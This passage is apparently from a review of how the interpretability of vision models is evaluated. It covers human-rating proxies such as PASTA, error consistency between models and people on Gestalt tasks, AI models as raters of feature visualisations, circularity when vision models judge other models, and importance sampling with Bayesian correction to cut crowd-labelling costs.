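| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
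| Would many different people understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a light alteration of the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong alteration? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The gap is large, but the human column is too high to be a fair upper limit, because each annotator's own answer helps determine the most common rating. If five people give 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the two who gave 4 match the most common rating partly because their own answers made it the most common. Comparing each annotator with the other four would be fairer. Even so, PASTA poorly predicts ease of understanding, the question closest to what most researchers mean by interpretability.

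Kazmierczak and colleagues used the version trained on the first question for their applications, so the score mainly measures plausibility. In one application, they chose the heatmap with the highest predicted rating for each image. These heatmaps had an average faithfulness score of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods, so choosing plausible heatmaps did not make faithfulness worse by this measure.

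Optimising a heatmap for the predicted rating is riskier. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the attribution method RISE to also use this rating. When they optimised only for the rating, it rose from 4.13 to 4.32 for one photograph's heatmap, but the heatmap's faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap highlighted some areas without justification and left out others. In a second example, the rating also rose, but faithfulness hardly changed. The researchers warn that a method optimised only for human preferences ignores what the model does.

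### Whether accurate models judge images as people do

These proxies use vision models in place of human perception. The Gestalt tests that Athreya published in August 2026 suggest that a more accurate model is not necessarily a better substitute.

Athreya compared 45 models with published human data on four tasks. The tasks were to recognise objects from black silhouettes, find the odd colour among three chart marks, count the groups of coloured points in a scatterplot, and find the odd object among three photographs. The models were 15 image encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and 30 models that answered in words, 23 of which were closed commercial models.

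For the silhouettes, Athreya had answers from ten people for each image and could check whether the models failed on the same images as the people did. Suppose people are right 72% of the time and a model 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20, or about 63%, of the images. Error consistency measures how far their actual agreement exceeds this 63%. If they agree on 80% of the images, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide.

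The average error consistency between two people was 0.489. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on silhouettes | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 | 0.800 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.372 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |
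| *Human average* | *0.719* | *0.489* |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four reached the human level of error consistency. All four were closed models that combined high accuracy with human-like mistakes. Several other closed models were equally accurate, but their mistakes were much less human-like. The test had only 80 silhouettes, so small differences between models mean little. Larger gaps appeared even within the Claude Opus series, where 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than 4.6, scored only 0.329 and 0.389 for error consistency.

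Encoders that were human-like on one task were also not reliably human-like on the others. DINOv2 was the best encoder at finding the odd colour, but only average at finding the odd object. CLIP was the best at finding the odd object, matching people's most common choice 50% of the time, compared with 39% for always choosing the same position.

The object task resembles the one that *AutoPsych* automates, so these results are a reason to test its similarity models directly, but they don't show that the method fails. Athreya didn't test DreamSim, which was trained on human similarity judgements. Also, picking the odd one out of three unrelated objects may be harder than finding an image that doesn't belong with others that share a feature.

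### AI models as raters

Language models that accept images can follow the same instructions as human participants. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a pilot study in which four people and two AI models rated the same 100 features of DINOv3. For each feature, three methods generated sets of four images meant to show what activates it. Without knowing which method had produced a set, the raters described what the four images had in common and rated the clarity of that shared element from 1 to 4.

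| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, first. The AI raters' averages also fall within the human range for every method, but the people differed so much that this is easy to achieve. For example, person 1 gave MACO an average of 2.77, while person 3 gave it 1.02, close to the lowest possible score.

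The raters disagreed about second place. The paper's main table gives a human average of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these figures match the averages for the first three raters only. With all four raters, MACO averages 2.02 and moves ahead of DiffExplainer, which averages 1.79. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, with an average of 2.88 across all four.

Averages over 100 features also can't show whether the raters agree about individual features, because GPT-5.4 could give the same average as a person while rating different features as clear. Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 as the only rater in a comparison of 100 single neurons with 100 sparse autoencoder features. It gave 74% of the features a score above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons. The large difference fits other evidence that single neurons often mix several patterns, but the percentages depend on GPT-5.4's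 scores for individual items, which the pilot did not check against people's.

### The circularity worry

Using one vision model to evaluate another is circular if both differ from human perception in the same way. Suppose a feature responds to a fine texture that appears in photographs of a dog, a rug and a hedge. People may see nothing in common between the three photographs, but a similarity model that is sensitive to the same texture could rate them as very similar. The feature would then get a high score even though people could not understand it.

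Shared training makes this more likely. DreamSim builds on models trained in ways similar to CLIP, and Zimmermann and colleagues scored CLIP models among others. A judge may also give higher scores to models related to it, which is one possible reason why CLIP's rank fell when Colin and colleagues replaced CLIP as the scorer of people's descriptions. Using several judges helps to reveal this bias, but not errors that all of them share.

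Calibration on human data, the usual answer to concerns about shared blind spots, does little to limit them in the machine interpretability score, because the score's one fitted parameter only changes the program's confidence. Adjusting that parameter can't separate two images that DreamSim rates as the same. Better evidence that the problem is limited comes from comparing the score with human results not used in the fitting. If shared blind spots were common among the tested units, the score would have rated many units as clear that people found confusing, and its correlation with human results for single units could hardly have come so close to the noise ceiling.

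This evidence applies to units like those that people judged. It is weaker when researchers use the score on a new kind of model, and weaker still when they train a network to increase it. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to use their score to train more interpretable networks. In their experiment, people also found the highest-scoring units easy, which is encouraging, but those units came from networks that were not trained to increase the score. Such training could produce units that score highly because of DreamSim's mistakes, much as optimising a heatmap for PASTA's predicted rating produced misleading highlights.

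Continuing to test a small random sample of units with people is a sensible precaution, especially for new types of model and after any training that uses the score. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, because testing only the highest-scoring units would miss those that people understand but that have low scores.

### Getting more from fewer human answers

Computed scores can also help researchers decide which questions to ask people. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces two techniques for testing whether a written explanation of a unit, such as "lizard", matches the unit's activations across all images, not just those that activate it most strongly. The paper measures this match as the correlation between the unit's activation and whether people say the concept is present.

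Labelling every image is expensive. Testing one explanation of one unit with three raters per image would cost about $600, according to an earlier version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). Labelling a random sample is cheaper but wasteful when the concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show a lizard, a random sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

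The first technique, importance sampling, shows people the most informative images more often and then corrects for the oversampling. SigLIP estimates whether each image contains the concept, and images are among the most likely to be selected when both this estimate and the unit's activation are unusually high. If SigLIP flags the 100 lizard photographs and the researchers draw half of their sample from them, each flagged photograph appears 50 times as often as it would in a random sample, so each answer about it counts one-fiftieth as much. Answers about the other photographs count about twice as much. In a sample of 100, the 50 lizards together count as one, which correctly gives lizards a 1% share.

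SigLIP's mistakes make the result less precise but don't bias it. If SigLIP overlooks a lizard, that photograph is less likely to appear in the sample, but the human answer about it counts for more when it does. Using SigLIP this way avoids most of the circularity problem because people still provide the answers.

The second technique corrects for careless or mistaken answers. In a test with clear concepts, crowd workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If one worker judged all 10,000 photographs at that error rate, we would expect 87 correct reports of a lizard and 1,287 false ones.

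Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the answers with an initial estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. With an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. If the initial chance of a lizard is 1%, one "yes" raises it to 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%. Two "yes" answers and one "no" leave it at 6%, whereas a majority vote would count the lizard as definitely present.

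The initial estimate can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. Using SigLIP makes the results more accurate for the same number of ratings but brings back some circularity, as the comparison of explanation methods in the 2025 version shows. Linear Explanations, which also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, scored highest. For a vision transformer, its average correlation was 0.238, compared with 0.186 for the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect. With the same initial estimate for every image, the figures were 0.151 and 0.123, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Using the same estimate for every image is therefore safer when a method under test relies on the same model as the scoring procedure.

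In the 2026 version, importance sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian correction reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together they cut the cost of the evaluation by a factor of about 40, compared with 150 in the 2025 version. Neither technique makes up for knowledge that the raters lack, so crowd workers may still favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require expertise.

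Importance sampling could also reduce the number of same-or-different questions people need to answer. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, most pairs of patches are easy, and almost any two models would agree on them. Researchers could ask people more often about pairs on which the models disagree, such as a paw and the grass around it, and give those answers less weight when estimating agreement over the whole image.
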